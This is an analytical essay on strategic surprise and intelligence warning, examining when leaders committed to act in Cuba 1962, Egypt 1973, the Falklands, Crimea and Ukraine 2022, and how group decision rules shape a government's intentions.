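Sherman Kent ran the office that drafted the American national estimates, and in 1962 he had to explain one of its worst estimates. The agencies completed CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) on 19 September, as Soviet arms poured into the island. They concluded that Moscow was mainly trying to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They acknowledged that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but said putting them there would go against Soviet practice and policy. On 14 October an American U-2 aircraft photographed the missile sites.

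Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba was nearly four months old when the American agencies published their estimate. The Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, approved his proposal on 24 May, provided Castro agreed. Castro did, and the Presidium confirmed the plan on 10 June. The first missiles reached Cuba around 8 September, so some were already on the island when the estimate was published.

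The wording of the estimate makes the error worse. Besides the missiles, the agencies considered whether the Soviets might send light bombers, submarines and short-range rockets. They wrote that a decision to send these would continue to depend on whether Moscow thought it could do so without provoking an American military response. The agencies treated this as a mystery, a choice the Soviet leaders had yet to make, but it was a secret, because the plan from the spring already included bombers and submarines.

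In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) accepts that the Soviets had decided months before to put missiles in Cuba, so he does not argue that the decision came too late to find. His defence is that the agencies had no evidence of it. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports from observers in Cuba that could be linked to the missiles. Kent thought that at most three of them should have made anyone stop and think, and all three arrived after the estimate was finished. Without direct evidence, the estimators relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and with Americans furious about Cuba, putting missiles there seemed an absurd risk.

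Kent also says that the estimators went wrong because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". They had correctly judged how the United States would react, and Khrushchev had not. Kent argues that this in a sense validated the estimate after the fact, and that no method could have predicted when an enemy would blunder.

Kent's point about evidence is fair, but his point about mistakes isn't much of a defence. The agencies' job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, and leaders make mistakes often enough for an estimator to allow for them. John McCone, then director of the CIA, did allow for this one, and felt the missiles were coming before the photographs showed them. Kent also blames the decision on an "aberrant faction" in Moscow that won for a while, but Khrushchev proposed the plan himself and the Presidium backed him unanimously.

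The CIA has since judged Kent more harshly than he judged himself. The introduction to CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* calls the episode one of the agencies' greatest estimating blunders. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, notes that Kent described many of the mental traps that catch analysts, and concludes that knowing about them is not enough.

### Egypt, 1973

Anwar Sadat committed himself even earlier. On 24 October 1972 the Egyptian president told his senior commanders to prepare for a limited war to cross the Suez Canal, whose east bank Israel had held since 1967. Some of them said the army wasn't ready, and within days he dismissed his war minister. The attack came on 6 October 1973, almost a year later.

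Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. This was a reasonable reading of Egyptian thinking until the autumn of 1972, when Sadat dropped the requirement. The Israelis kept the theory, and on 5 October 1973, with the Egyptian army massed along the Suez Canal, they still rated the probability of war as low.

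Israel had about forty days to discover a settled plan that two governments shared, even if Sadat decided on war only in late August 1973, when he and the Syrian president fixed the day. A defender of the argument could choose that date because Sadat sent an adviser to talk to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, early that year, and might have called off the war for a good enough offer. His plan before late August would then have been only conditional. But a conditional plan was also well worth finding, because Israel knew better than anyone whether it was about to make Sadat an offer.

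### The dates side by side

The commitment row gives the first date on which the leaders had a plan to act, even a conditional one. If they suspended the plan or attached a condition to it, the table also gives the later date.

| | Falklands | China in Korea | Afghanistan | Cuba | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First serious consideration | December 1981 | July–August 1950 | 17–19 March 1979, when the Politburo refused | April–May 1962 | 1971, Sadat's "year of decision" |
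| Planning ordered | 12 January 1982 | July 1950, for a border army | 10 December 1979 | May 1962 | 24 October 1972, for a limited war |
| Commitment | 26 March 1982 | 5 October 1950; suspended on the 12th, renewed on the 13th | 12 December 1979 | 24 May 1962, if Castro agreed; confirmed on 10 June | 24 October 1972; day fixed in late August 1973 |
| Formal order | 31 March or 1 April 1982 | 8 October 1950; final order on the 18th | 24 December 1979 | 10 June 1962 | 1 October 1973 |
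| Act | 2 April 1982, landing | 19 October 1950, crossing of the Yalu | 25 December 1979, crossing of the border | About 8 September 1962, first missiles arrive | 6 October 1973, attack |
| Days from commitment to act | 7 | 14, or 6 from the renewal | 13 | About 107 | 347, or about 40 from the fixing of the day |
| What intelligence said | 31 March, morning: Argentina does not want to use force first. Evening: action set for 2 April | 12 October: full intervention not probable in 1950 | 14 September: small Soviet combat units may have arrived. 24 December: airlift detected | 19 September: missiles would go against Soviet policy | 5 October: low probability of war |

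In the first three cases, the leaders committed themselves no more than about two weeks before acting. In the Cuban case they did so months ahead, and in the Egyptian case at least five weeks ahead and probably most of a year. The late-decision argument therefore doesn't apply to Cuba or Egypt, though there may be other defenses of Kent and the Israelis.

A formal order is a poor guide to when a leader decided. Mao signed his order, suspended it, and had to decide again. Sadat signed his five days before the attack, so an investigator who had only the order would conclude that he decided late.

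### What follows when the decision was late

Intelligence can find only what exists, but a lot exists before a decision, even if the rival's leaders decide in the final week. There may be a conditional plan, an army on a border, a faction pushing for war, or a leader with a record of reacting badly to humiliation.

The conclusion that intelligence did not fail also depends on the seldom stated premise that the only job of intelligence is to find settled intentions. Kent would not have accepted this premise. He wrote, in different terms, that national estimates deal with mysteries as well as secrets. One of his examples of a mystery is what the Soviet Union's stance in Cuba will be next year. Its leaders may have put off the question, he says, or they may have decided and then change their minds. He compares it to asking people how they will spend next year's holiday. He thought such guesses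 were part of an estimator's ordinary work, and that saying only that time would tell was no use to people who had to plan.

Such guesses can be good. In July 1981 the British Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, warned of a high risk that Argentina would turn to more forcible measures swiftly and without warning if its government grew frustrated with the negotiations. The analysts described this disposition about eight months before anyone acted on it, when Galtieri was not yet president and Anaya had not yet told anyone to revive the plans of 1968.

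The Franks committee mentions this warning in the same chapter in which it finds that nobody could have foreseen the invasion. The warning and the finding are compatible if "the invasion" means a landing on 2 April. In the House of Commons debate on the report, which the Margaret Thatcher Foundation has put online, one member objected that the committee had asked whether the government could have foreseen an invasion on that date rather than at some other time. In his view, the answer did not clear ministers of the real charge.

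A late decision therefore shows only that a service did not miss a settled plan, because there was none. It does not show whether the service judged the odds well, which the CIA did badly in October 1950 and Turner did rather well in September 1979.

### Were the cases picked because they surprised?

All five cases ended in surprise, as do most cases in the literature on surprise, so they can't be used to work out how often late decisions cause surprises. The five countries surprised somebody whether they acted one week after committing or almost a year after, so these cases also can't be used to work out how much the interval matters.

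A proper test would also need late decisions that intelligence agencies predicted, and crises in which a leader decided at the last minute to hold back. These cases are harder to find because governments seldom appoint committees to study them. The Falklands dispute may contain one example. In November 1977 the British government, worried about Argentina, secretly sent ships to the South Atlantic. No attack came. Perhaps the Argentine leaders never seriously considered one, or they were undecided and something other than the ships put them off. The following year Argentina came to the brink of war with Chile over three islands in the Beagle Channel, but its leaders did not go to war.

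The best reply is that the late-decision argument is about one surprise at a time. The claim that the British could not have known on 25 March that Argentina would land on 2 April depends only on the junta in March 1982, not on how other governments behave. That reply works, but anyone who relies on it can't also say that "many" or "most" surprises are like this, because three cases out of five don't show how common such surprises are when nobody drew the five at random.

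Hindsight is a separate problem, because once we know what happened, the few reports that pointed to it stand out from the rest. Kent complained that an analyst could find support for almost any theory in the mass of reporting from Cuba. The Franks committee took care to ask whether people's views had been reasonable given the information they had at the time. But hindsight can also make analysts look less at fault than they were. The committee asked all its witnesses (ministers, officials and islanders) whether, at any point before the end of March, they had thought an invasion was likely at the beginning of April, and they all said no. Their answers are decent evidence that nobody foresaw the invasion, but much weaker evidence that it was impossible to foresee.

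### Can official inquiries judge their own side?

"They decided too late" is a comfortable finding for an inquiry because it blames nobody at home. Thatcher's government appointed the Franks committee, which cleared the government, and the former prime minister James Callaghan called the report a whitewash. Kent was defending an estimate from his own office. The CIA reviewed its own reporting on Afghanistan, found that its publications had followed events "in a professional manner", and blamed part of the difficulty on the secretive habits of Russians and Afghans.

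In the Falklands case, both governments had a reason to favour the argument that Argentina decided too late for Britain to find out. The British could say that nobody could have known, and the Argentine commanders could say that they had responded to British provocation over South Georgia. Anaya argues that the planning was due to finish only in the last quarter of 1982. He cites the Franks Report as proof that London knew Argentina had no intention, on 9 March, of taking the islands on 2 April. Agreement between enemies on the date of a decision is normally good evidence, but it is weaker here because a late date suited both sides.

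The Rattenbach commission's findings are useful here because it had no reason to protect either British intelligence or the junta. It criticized the commanders harshly and called their haste inexplicable. It dated the decision several days earlier than the Franks committee did, which weakens the committee's claim, but it still found only a week between the decision and the landing. Checking an inquiry against the rival's own records is the best general reply to the objection. For Afghanistan, Politburo minutes show that the CIA did not miss a decision in the summer, because none had been made.

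Some inquiries also blame their own side. The Israeli commission that examined the 1973 war recommended removing the head of military intelligence, though it was gentler with the ministers above him. Even the Franks committee thought British officials had given too little weight to Argentina's hardening position after talks in February. It also thought the government should have reversed its decision to withdraw HMS Endurance, the only regular naval ship in the area. An inquiry may protect its government more by choosing a convenient question, as the Franks committee did when it asked about 2 April, than by falsifying dates.

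### How well do archives date a commitment?

In many cases, documents are a poor guide to when leaders decided. Orders are signed and dated, but a commitment may leave no record, so historians who rely on documents will tend to date it too late and make the late-decision argument look stronger than it is. The Argentine junta kept no minutes of its meeting of 4 January 1982, where it first called for a study of a landing. When the Rattenbach commission asked senior officers for dates, they gave answers like "the middle of March".

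Even a written statement of intent can mislead. Chinese editors have published a telegram of 2 October 1950 in which Mao tells Stalin that China will send troops. Russian archives hold the message that the Soviet ambassador forwarded, in which Mao says that China had better wait. Mao seems to have drafted the first telegram and not sent it. China decided to send troops three days later, so a spy who photographed the draft would have reported a decision that had not yet been made.

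A surprise decision is even harder to find when a government commits itself in conditional stages, as Japan's did in 1941, or when one leader keeps the decision to himself, as Vladimir Putin may have done over Crimea in 2014 and Ukraine in 2022.

One reply is to check whether the earliest and latest dates the evidence allows give different answers about whether a decision was made too late to find. They don't for Cuba and Egypt, where even the latest plausible dates leave the other side weeks to find out. The decision on Afghanistan might go back to the meeting of 8 December, which changes little. The date matters a great deal for the Falklands, because if the junta settled on invading in January and kept up the talks as a cover, British intelligence had eighty days to discover a plan.

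The junta's other arrangements make this unlikely, because it had timed none of them for a landing in April. In December Anaya had asked for new strike and patrol aircraft to be in the country before 1 June. The joint staff had not finished planning for a British counter-attack. A large part of Britain's surface fleet was due to leave service from May, as the newspapers had reported, and the Rattenbach commission thought it obvious that Argentina should have waited until then. Most likely, the commanders had meant to keep the option for later in the year and then used it early. Behaviour of this kind is often better evidence of when leaders committed themselves than the date on a signed order.

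### Isn't the planning itself a warning?

Lawrence Freedman wrote the British official history of the Falklands campaign. According to *Lawrence Freedman*, a review of that history, he agrees that the junta took the key decision only the day before the landing, but rejects the Franks committee's verdict that nobody could have foreseen it. The reviewer points out that warships and troops have to be assembled beforehand.

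This is the strongest of the objections because one can accept that the decisions were late and still deny that they matter so much. Every leader in the table who decided late had already prepared. Mao had his border army three months before he used it. The junta had three officers writing an invasion plan from January. La Nación's *Necesidad política, decisión militar* reports that on 2 March Galtieri told the army's head of operations that the junta was preparing to occupy the islands. A leader can decide on Friday to land the following Friday only if others have already prepared the landing.

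A defender of the intelligence services can answer that military staffs write plans for wars that never happen. The Argentine navy's invasion plan dated from 1968. An analyst who had warned of invasion every year because the plan existed would have been wrong thirteen times before he was right, and ministers would have stopped listening well before then.

The answer holds for old plans as evidence of intention, but it is much weaker for new work on an old plan. The work of early 1982 was unusual. The junta bypassed the joint staff, which normally did such planning. It insisted on extreme secrecy, which the Rattenbach commission thought was hard to justify if the plan was only a precaution. It also moved the plan's earliest date up from July to May. None of this proves an intention, but each piece should have made one seem more likely to anyone who knew of it.

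British intelligence learned little of the planning, partly because it was not looking very hard. In October 1981 the Joint Intelligence Committee told the agencies that it needed more on Argentine intentions, but nobody gave them extra resources. The agencies told the Franks committee that more resources would not necessarily have given them access to the very small circle that made the junta's decisions. That is probably true of the decision on 26 March, but it is less convincing for the preparations, since a landing force needs ships, marines and fuel. The Franks committee noted that Britain had no satellite photographs of Argentine military movements and thought direct coverage might have given some warning of them.

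The analysts in London could also have looked again at what they already had. The Latin America group met eighteen times between July 1981 and March 1982 without discussing the Falklands. In November, December and January the responsible staff considered whether to revise the July warning, and each time they decided nothing important had changed. In March they started a new assessment for a ministerial meeting planned for the 16th, but the meeting did not take place and they never finished the assessment.

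## Decisions kept in one leader's head: Crimea 2014 and Ukraine 2022

Early in 2015 a senior Ukrainian official told a closed briefing in Davos that Kiev did not know what Vladimir Putin wanted, and that Putin did not know either. Weiss (2015), in *Putin the Improviser*, repeats the remark approvingly. The two claims need separate evidence. If Putin did not know what he wanted, he had no plan, but Kiev's ignorance may only mean that he kept his plans to himself.

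A plan that exists in only one mind is still a secret, and a full-access reader would find it at once, even if a real spy had no hope of doing so. People who write about Putin often overlook this. They show that he told almost nobody and conclude that he had not decided.

### What changes when one person decides

Weiss dates the concentration of power in Moscow to 2012, when Putin returned to the presidency. One insider told Weiss that even some professional hockey trades needed Putin's approval. As the crisis in Ukraine grew in the winter of 2013–14, Putin further narrowed his circle of advisers to old associates with backgrounds in intelligence and military operations.

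A leader who decides alone leaves a foreign service fewer papers to steal and fewer people to recruit or eavesdrop on. The Politburo argued about Afghanistan for three days in March 1979 and left minutes, but a lone leader need not write anything down. *Can Intelligence Tell How Far Putin Will Go?* (Walton 2022) calls the intentions of such an autocrat the "Holy Grail" for any intelligence service. Ilya Ponomaryov, the only deputy in the lower house of parliament to vote against annexing Crimea, said that Putin had excluded even his own Presidential Administration from the decision. If Ponomaryov was right, an agent in that office, normally a superb source, could have reported in good faith that nothing was going on.

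A leader who has told nobody about a plan can also change his mind more easily than one who has had to persuade his colleagues, as Mao did over two days in October 1950 before going to war. He can drop the plan without anyone knowing he had one. So even a correct report of his intention may soon be out of date.

Concentrated power makes a settled plan harder to find and probably makes late and reversed decisions more common. Weiss thinks that Putin's decisions became short-term and often contradictory once real debate had stopped. None of this shows that he was undecided on any particular day.

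A leader who decides alone still needs others to carry out an invasion. Former American intelligence officials told The Intercept that as Putin issued orders in early 2022, each official who needed to know had to notify others, so an operation of that size could not stay secret for long. A foreign intelligence service may thus detect a hidden decision when the leader starts giving orders, which can be long after he made it.

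### Crimea, 2014

Crimea belonged to Ukraine, but most of its people were sympathetic to Russia, and the Russian Black Sea Fleet leased a base there, in Sevastopol. In late 2013 Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's pro-Russian president, backed out of an agreement with the European Union, which set off huge protests. He fled Kiev on 21 February 2014. Russian special forces took over the peninsula within days, and Russia annexed it in March after a referendum held under Russian control.

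In *Why Putin Took Crimea* (2016), the political scientist Daniel Treisman makes the best case that Putin improvised. A source close to Oleg Belaventsev, who commanded the operation, told him that Moscow put special forces on alert on 18 February and that Putin ordered troops to blockade Ukrainian bases in Crimea on the 20th. The troops didn't begin the blockade until the 23rd. Yanukovych had signed a deal with the opposition on the 21st to hold early elections, and Treisman thinks Putin could still have called off the mission if the deal had held.

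The military operation went smoothly, but the politics was disorganized. Belaventsev, who did not know Crimea, offered the premiership to an elderly Communist, Leonid Grach, then had to phone him a day later to withdraw the offer because Grach had fallen out with most of the influential people there. The job went to Sergei Aksyonov, a businessman with the underworld nickname "Goblin". On 27 February the Crimean parliament called a referendum for 25 May on greater autonomy within Ukraine. It then brought the vote forward twice, and on 6 March it changed the question to joining Russia.

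Treisman concludes that the Kremlin settled on annexation by 4 March, more than a week after the troops had moved, because it could find no safe way out. If Putin had withdrawn, he would have looked weak, Kiev could have prosecuted his supporters, and Russia might have lost the naval base.

Putin's own account is similar. He told Treisman at a reception in October 2015 that the operation was "spontaneous" and "not at all" planned long in advance. He has said that he first told aides on the morning of 23 February to start work on returning Crimea to Russia. But if Treisman's source is right, the troops had their first orders on 20 February. Putin had a reason to prefer the later date, because he justified the seizure by saying that a coup had overthrown Yanukovych, who was still in office on the 20th.

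Other accounts give different dates. Politico, summarising a New York Times story, reports that Putin and three senior officials decided on 25 or 26 February to invade. Kravtsova (2014), in *Observers Say Russia Had Crimea Plan for Years*, reports that most observers put the final decision to annex in late January, by which time it was clear that Yanukovych would lose power.

The dates conflict less than they seem to, because "the decision on Crimea" can mean the order to blockade the bases, the takeover of the peninsula, or the annexation. The January date is the hardest to accept. If Putin had decided on annexation by then, it is odd that Crimea's parliament was still planning a referendum on autonomy a month later, though the plan could have been a cover.

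### The plan on the General Staff's shelf

Several people who knew the Kremlin doubted that anyone could have improvised all this. Gleb Pavlovsky, a former Kremlin spin doctor, told Kravtsova that nobody can send military intelligence's special forces into another country without a plan, and that the General Staff must have had this one for years. Andrei Soldatov, who studies the Russian security services, agreed that the preparation may have been old but thought the decision was quick. He thinks the Kremlin keeps several plans for any problem, which can sit unused for years until something happens and Putin asks for one. Sasse's *Revisiting the 2014 Annexation of Crimea* (2017)
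 argues that the fall of Yanukovych let Putin "enact a pre-prepared contingency plan unanticipated in the West".

A commentary from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, goes further and denies that Putin was improvising his overall strategy. It cites a strategy document that the newspaper Novaya Gazeta obtained and Putin's admission in a documentary that he planned and orchestrated the takeover. The admission settles very little about whether he improvised, because a president can plan and orchestrate something in a week.

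Treisman uses the Novaya Gazeta document as evidence for the opposite view. He describes it as a memo circulating in the Russian government in February 2014 that proposed annexing Crimea and other regions if Yanukovych fell. He argues that if officials were still passing around something so speculative less than a month before the operation, Putin had probably not adopted a plan. Treisman also cites a Russian journalist's report that Nikolai Patrushev, the Kremlin's top security official, was "pleasantly surprised" in December 2013 when the speaker of Crimea's parliament told him that Crimea would be ready to "go to Russia" if Yanukovych were overthrown.

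Some of Treisman's other evidence is weaker than he suggests. He notes that in December 2013 Russia promised Yanukovych's government a $3 billion loan, which Putin would have found an excuse to delay if he had expected Yanukovych to fall. This is good evidence that Putin did not then intend to take Crimea in February, but it is hardly evidence against a conditional plan, since a leader can commit to acting on an event he thinks unlikely. Treisman also notes that Russia had talked for more than ten years about a bridge to Crimea without finishing a feasibility study. That makes a long-standing plan to conquer Crimea improbable, but planners preparing for an emergency would not have waited for a bridge.

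Someone who had applied the full-access test in mid-January 2014 would probably have found a military plan for Crimea in the General Staff's files. They would also have found that Putin regretted the loss of Soviet territory and strongly wished to keep Sevastopol, but probably had no intention of annexing anything that winter.

It is harder to say whether Putin was already committed to using the plan if Yanukovych fell. Without that commitment, the plan was only an option prepared by staff. Patrushev's surprise and the muddle over the premiership suggest that nobody had thought through the political side of the operation, so Putin was most likely disposed to protect the base and had a ready means of doing it. The evidence for this is thin because nobody has published the General Staff's plan, and the February dates depend heavily on one unnamed source.

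American intelligence may have found much of what there was to find. Kravtsova cites a Wall Street Journal report that as early as December, American agencies told the White House that Putin was interested in Crimea becoming part of Russia. Officials also suspected that Russia was moving small numbers of highly trained troops there. In December, Putin may have had nothing firmer than a preference. Even so, the annexation astounded expert analysts, according to the political scientist Kimberly Marten in a commentary for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. She thinks it had no obvious trigger. An analyst who knew how much Sevastopol mattered to Putin could at least have asked what he would do about the base if Yanukovych fell.

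### What American officials said before the invasion of 2022

In April 2021 American intelligence saw Russia moving large numbers of troops towards Ukraine. Most later returned to their bases, but some soldiers and equipment stayed, which would make a second mobilisation quicker. The second build-up began in October. By then, American intelligence indicated that a major attack was likely, according to *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024). Officials later said they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained its plans in "extraordinary detail".

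At the start of November, CIA director William Burns went to Moscow to warn Putin against invading Ukraine. Putin was in Sochi, isolated from all but a few confidants, and they spoke by telephone. RealClearHistory's *How West Botched Putin's March to War in Ukraine* (2022) reports that Putin did not deny planning an invasion. He calmly listed his grievances and told Burns that Ukraine wasn't a real country.

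Burns and the American ambassador, John Sullivan, also confronted Patrushev, who said nothing about an invasion. Burns took the look in Patrushev's eye to mean that the Russian army could do what it wanted. According to Geopolitic.ro (2023), the two Americans then told President Biden that Moscow had made up its mind.

In December, however, the CIA's classified reports concluded that Putin had not yet committed himself to an invasion. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, was saying the same in public. American intelligence agencies repeated the judgment in January, although the Russian army was by then taking the logistical steps it needed to move. "I think Putin was still keeping his options open," a senior intelligence official told The Intercept.

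Meanwhile, the warnings became very specific about Russia's plans, but not about whether Putin had decided to invade. In December The Washington Post reported that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. In January American officials said that Moscow meant to stage an incident in eastern Ukraine as a pretext, and the British government described a plot to install a pro-Russian leadership in Kyiv. Officials thought an attack was likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February, but both dates were wrong.

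On 18 February Biden said he was "convinced" that Putin had decided and would attack within days. American agencies had intelligence that Russian commanders had been ordered to proceed, as Dan Lomas noted in *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, a commentary he wrote for RUSI, the London defence institute, as the invasion began. Russian troops crossed the border on the 24th.

### Did Putin decide late, or hide an early decision?

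Soon after the invasion, American intelligence officials told The Intercept that Putin had not made his final decision until just before he attacked. The Intercept added that he might have decided earlier, since the officials would not say what intelligence they had relied on.

If the Americans were reading Putin's own communications, they may have known when he made up his mind. Several former officials doubted this and thought the agencies had more likely intercepted other people's communications in the Russian government and military. In that case, the agencies learned in February only that Putin had begun to tell people, and they may have mistaken this for the moment he decided, as historians do when they date a decision from a signed order.

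Gustafson and colleagues call the judgment that Putin would decide at the last minute "certainly an accurate one". They support it by noting that the invasion surprised even members of the Russian government and armed forces. But their surprise shows only that Putin had not told them, which doesn't establish when he decided.

In *'Now or Never'*, the historian Geoffrey Roberts (2022) reconstructs Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022 mostly from Putin's public statements. He thinks the final choice was "last-minute", though the military groundwork must have begun many months before. On 17 December 2021 Russia published its demand for a formal end to NATO expansion, and on 26 January 2022 the West refused to guarantee in writing that Ukraine would never join. As late as 14 February, Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, told Putin on television that the chances of an agreement were "far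 from exhausted".

Roberts suggests the final trigger might have been Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky's speech in Munich on 19 February, which Roberts says included a threat to reacquire nuclear weapons. He also points to a sharp rise in shelling in eastern Ukraine between 17 and 21 February.

The speech came a day after Biden said that Putin had decided, so it cannot have been the trigger if Russian commanders already had their orders. The shelling might have resulted from the decision, since the Americans had been predicting a staged incident for weeks. Roberts also concedes that Putin's rhetoric may have masked an intention he already had, which is a serious weakness in an account that relies on that rhetoric.

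On 21 February Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council to discuss recognising two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent. Patrushev and Sergey Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, both favoured one more approach to the Americans. Naryshkin then got flustered and backed absorbing the regions into Russia, which was not the proposal. Roberts finds the discussion more open than Western reporters did, and infers that Putin may already have decided on war without telling his government. If so, Putin was still hiding the decision three days before the invasion, and the meeting does not show how long he had been hiding it.

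Some evidence suggests that Putin had already committed himself to invading in 2021. Pentagon analysts warned during the autumn build-up that the deployment was much larger and more expensive than a bluff required. Important units that had gone to Belarus for an exercise in September stayed there afterwards with large stocks of ammunition. Mikhail Mishustin, the prime minister, told the meeting on 21 February that his government had been preparing for sanctions for months. All of this fits a settled plan, but it also fits a leader who had not decided whether to invade and was preparing on a very large scale to keep the option open.

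Putin may instead have had a conditional plan. When a journalist asked him on 23 December whether he would invade, he answered that Russia's actions would depend on unconditional guarantees of its security. Perhaps he had decided in the autumn to attack unless he got them. In that case, Burns could have been right that Moscow had made up its mind, and the CIA could also have been right that Putin had not committed to invading. But if Putin was sure that the West would refuse, the condition made little practical difference.

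The evidence that Putin gave the order late is stronger than the evidence that he decided late. Still, the CIA's view that he had not yet decided deserves some weight, because the agency reached it in December 2021 and January 2022, before there was any surprise to explain. The Franks committee, by contrast, found that Argentina had decided late when it was explaining why the Falklands invasion had surprised Britain.

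### What evidence would settle it?

The poor state of the Russian troops does not show when Putin decided to invade, although people have cited it as evidence for both an early and a late decision. The Intercept suggests that a last-minute decision could explain why the army seemed so unprepared. Geopolitic.ro attributes the same problem to concealment, because Putin hid his intentions from his own soldiers even after he knew that Washington had discovered his plans. The soldiers would have had too little time to prepare in either case. Andrey Kortunov, a member of a Kremlin panel of foreign policy advisers, told Sky News after the invasion that he was shocked, but he would have been just as shocked if Putin had decided the previous summer.

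To tell a late decision from a hidden one, a historian needs to find something Putin would have done differently in the two cases. His instructions to the diplomats who negotiated in January would be a good place to look. If he told them which concessions would be enough and what the army would do if the Americans made them, he was probably still open to calling off the attack, but probably not if he told them to refuse whatever the Americans offered.

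Dated military drafts would also help. A draft order setting the attack for 16 February, later changed to the 24th, would show that Biden's warning to the allies was right when he gave it, and that Putin was committed earlier than the final orders suggest.

Some evidence that looks decisive rules out a bluff but doesn't show that a leader has decided to invade. American officials took the movement of blood supplies towards the border very seriously, since an army that is only posturing has little use for them. But a leader who is undecided and wants to be able to invade at a day's notice needs blood at the front as much as one who has decided.

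Any papers that could answer the question are presumably in Moscow, and Putin may have written nothing down.

### Warning without knowing whether he had decided

The American and British agencies still warned of the invasion successfully. Gustafson and colleagues judge that Russia achieved some tactical surprise in February 2022 but no strategic surprise, and that the warning gave Western governments time to equip and train the Ukrainians. If Putin did decide at the last minute, the agencies had already been warning about the invasion for months. So warning is possible even when a leader decides late, contrary to the late-decision argument.

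Specialists in warning had long known that they could not wait for the decision. Gustafson and colleagues quote Cynthia Grabo, who wrote a standard study of the subject, as saying that once troops are in position, a government usually has to give the order to attack only a few hours beforehand. They also quote Douglas Nicoll, a British intelligence official who reviewed the problem in the 1980s and found that preparations can last up to a year, while the final deployment is quite short.

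Estonia's foreign intelligence service handled this well. It reported that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February, after which "only a political decision is required to launch the operation". Ministers learned from this when they had to be ready, without the service claiming to know Putin's intentions.

Other services had much the same information about the troops but reached different conclusions. French military intelligence said afterwards that it had a "clear and comprehensive" picture of the build-up. It thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost", and that Russia had other options and would wait for better weather before any attack. It changed its mind only on the evening before the invasion, after seeing intelligence from allies.

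The French were right that an invasion would bring Russia heavy losses. By August 2023, American officials privately estimated 300,000 Russian casualties, including 120,000 dead. But the French wrongly assumed that Putin saw the danger too, the same mistake Sherman Kent's office had made about Khrushchev in 1962. Zelensky's government also believed until just before the invasion that Russia was bluffing or would not dare to attack.

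In late January 2022 Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said that Russia was prepared to attack but that the decision had "not yet been made". The CIA was reporting almost the same thing that month. Both services may have been right about Putin's state of mind, but they drew very different conclusions from it. Kahl thought that "thousands" of scenarios were still open, and he was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began. The Americans judged that Putin, though undecided, was likely to attack, and they had been telling their allies to prepare.

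## Whether a government of many people has an intention

By most accounts, a spy who wanted to know what Russia intended in early 2022 had to learn the intentions of only one person. In most governments, several people have to agree before an army moves, and they may want different things. Each may have intentions, but it is less clear what it means for the government to have one.

### Is "the state intends" shorthand?

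Scholars of international relations often write about states as if they had beliefs and aims. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, observes that most of them, if asked, say they don't mean this literally, and that "Britain intends" is a convenient way of talking about what certain British people intend. Michael Bratman has the most developed version of this view. He holds that a group intends something when its members each intend that they do it together, their plans interlock, and they all know this about one another, and that the group has no further intention of its own.

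Wendt thinks the shorthand view leaves something out, because the American intention to invade Iraq did not depend much on which officials held it, and a state can keep its identity after all its members have been replaced. He also argues that no individual can intend a war, because no individual can wage one. That argument is weaker than he suggests, since Bratman designed his account for things people can only do together. A better argument is that a group can intend what hardly any of its members want.

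Philip Pettit shows how this can happen with an example in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. Three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge believes only the first, another believes only the second, and the third believes neither. If they vote on the retrial itself, they grant it by two to one. If they vote on each ground separately, they reject both by two to one and must refuse the retrial.

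A cabinet could go to war the same way. Suppose three ministers have agreed to fight if a neighbour has sunk an ally's ship and their treaty covers that ship. The first minister believes both claims are true. The second believes only that the neighbour sank the ship, and the third believes only that the treaty covers it. Each claim gets two votes, so a cabinet that stands by its votes goes to war, although two of the three ministers think it shouldn't.

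In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit conclude that a group cannot stay consistent by taking the majority view on every question as it comes up. It has to make its answers fit together, so some will differ from what most members think. List and Pettit call a group that manages this an agent in its own right, though they don't believe in any mysterious mind that exists apart from the members.

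Critics accept the puzzle but reject the conclusion drawn from it. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and treats the puzzle as a problem of institutional design. Members can also vote strategically. For example, the second minister could stop the war by denying that the neighbour sank the ship, and explaining his vote would require looking at what he wanted. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, doubts that any real state is the perfect corporate agent he describes.

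An intelligence officer does not have to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that he can study only officials' minds, their papers, and the rules that turn their views into orders. He does have to study the rules, though. If he only counted the ministers who favoured war, he would wrongly report that the cabinet was going to stay out. For his purposes, a government has an intention once the people who can commit it have settled on a plan by a procedure the others will accept, and officials have begun to plan around it, even if some of those officials think it is a mistake.

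### A cabinet that can be led to any answer

Sometimes a government's rules for making decisions matter more than any member's opinion. For example, a cabinet of three equal factions might have to choose between an attack, a blockade and negotiation.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attack | Blockade | Negotiation |
| B | Blockade | Negotiation | Attack |
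| C | Negotiation | Attack | Blockade |

Of the cabinet's three factions, A and C prefer attack to blockade, A and B prefer blockade to negotiation, and B and C prefer negotiation to attack. Every option therefore loses a vote against one of the others, so whatever the cabinet chooses, two factions would have preferred the same alternative.

Suppose the chair first calls a vote between attack and blockade, then one between the winner and negotiation. Attack wins the first vote and loses the second, so the cabinet negotiates. If the chair instead starts with blockade against negotiation, blockade wins, then loses to attack, so the cabinet attacks. The factions' preferences are the same in both cases. If they vote honestly, the option the chair saves for the final vote always wins.

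A spy who knew every faction's ranking but not the agenda could not say which option the cabinet would choose. He could still report that all three were possible, that a majority could challenge any result, and which agenda would lead to which result. If he also knew who set the agenda and what that person wanted, he could make a good guess.

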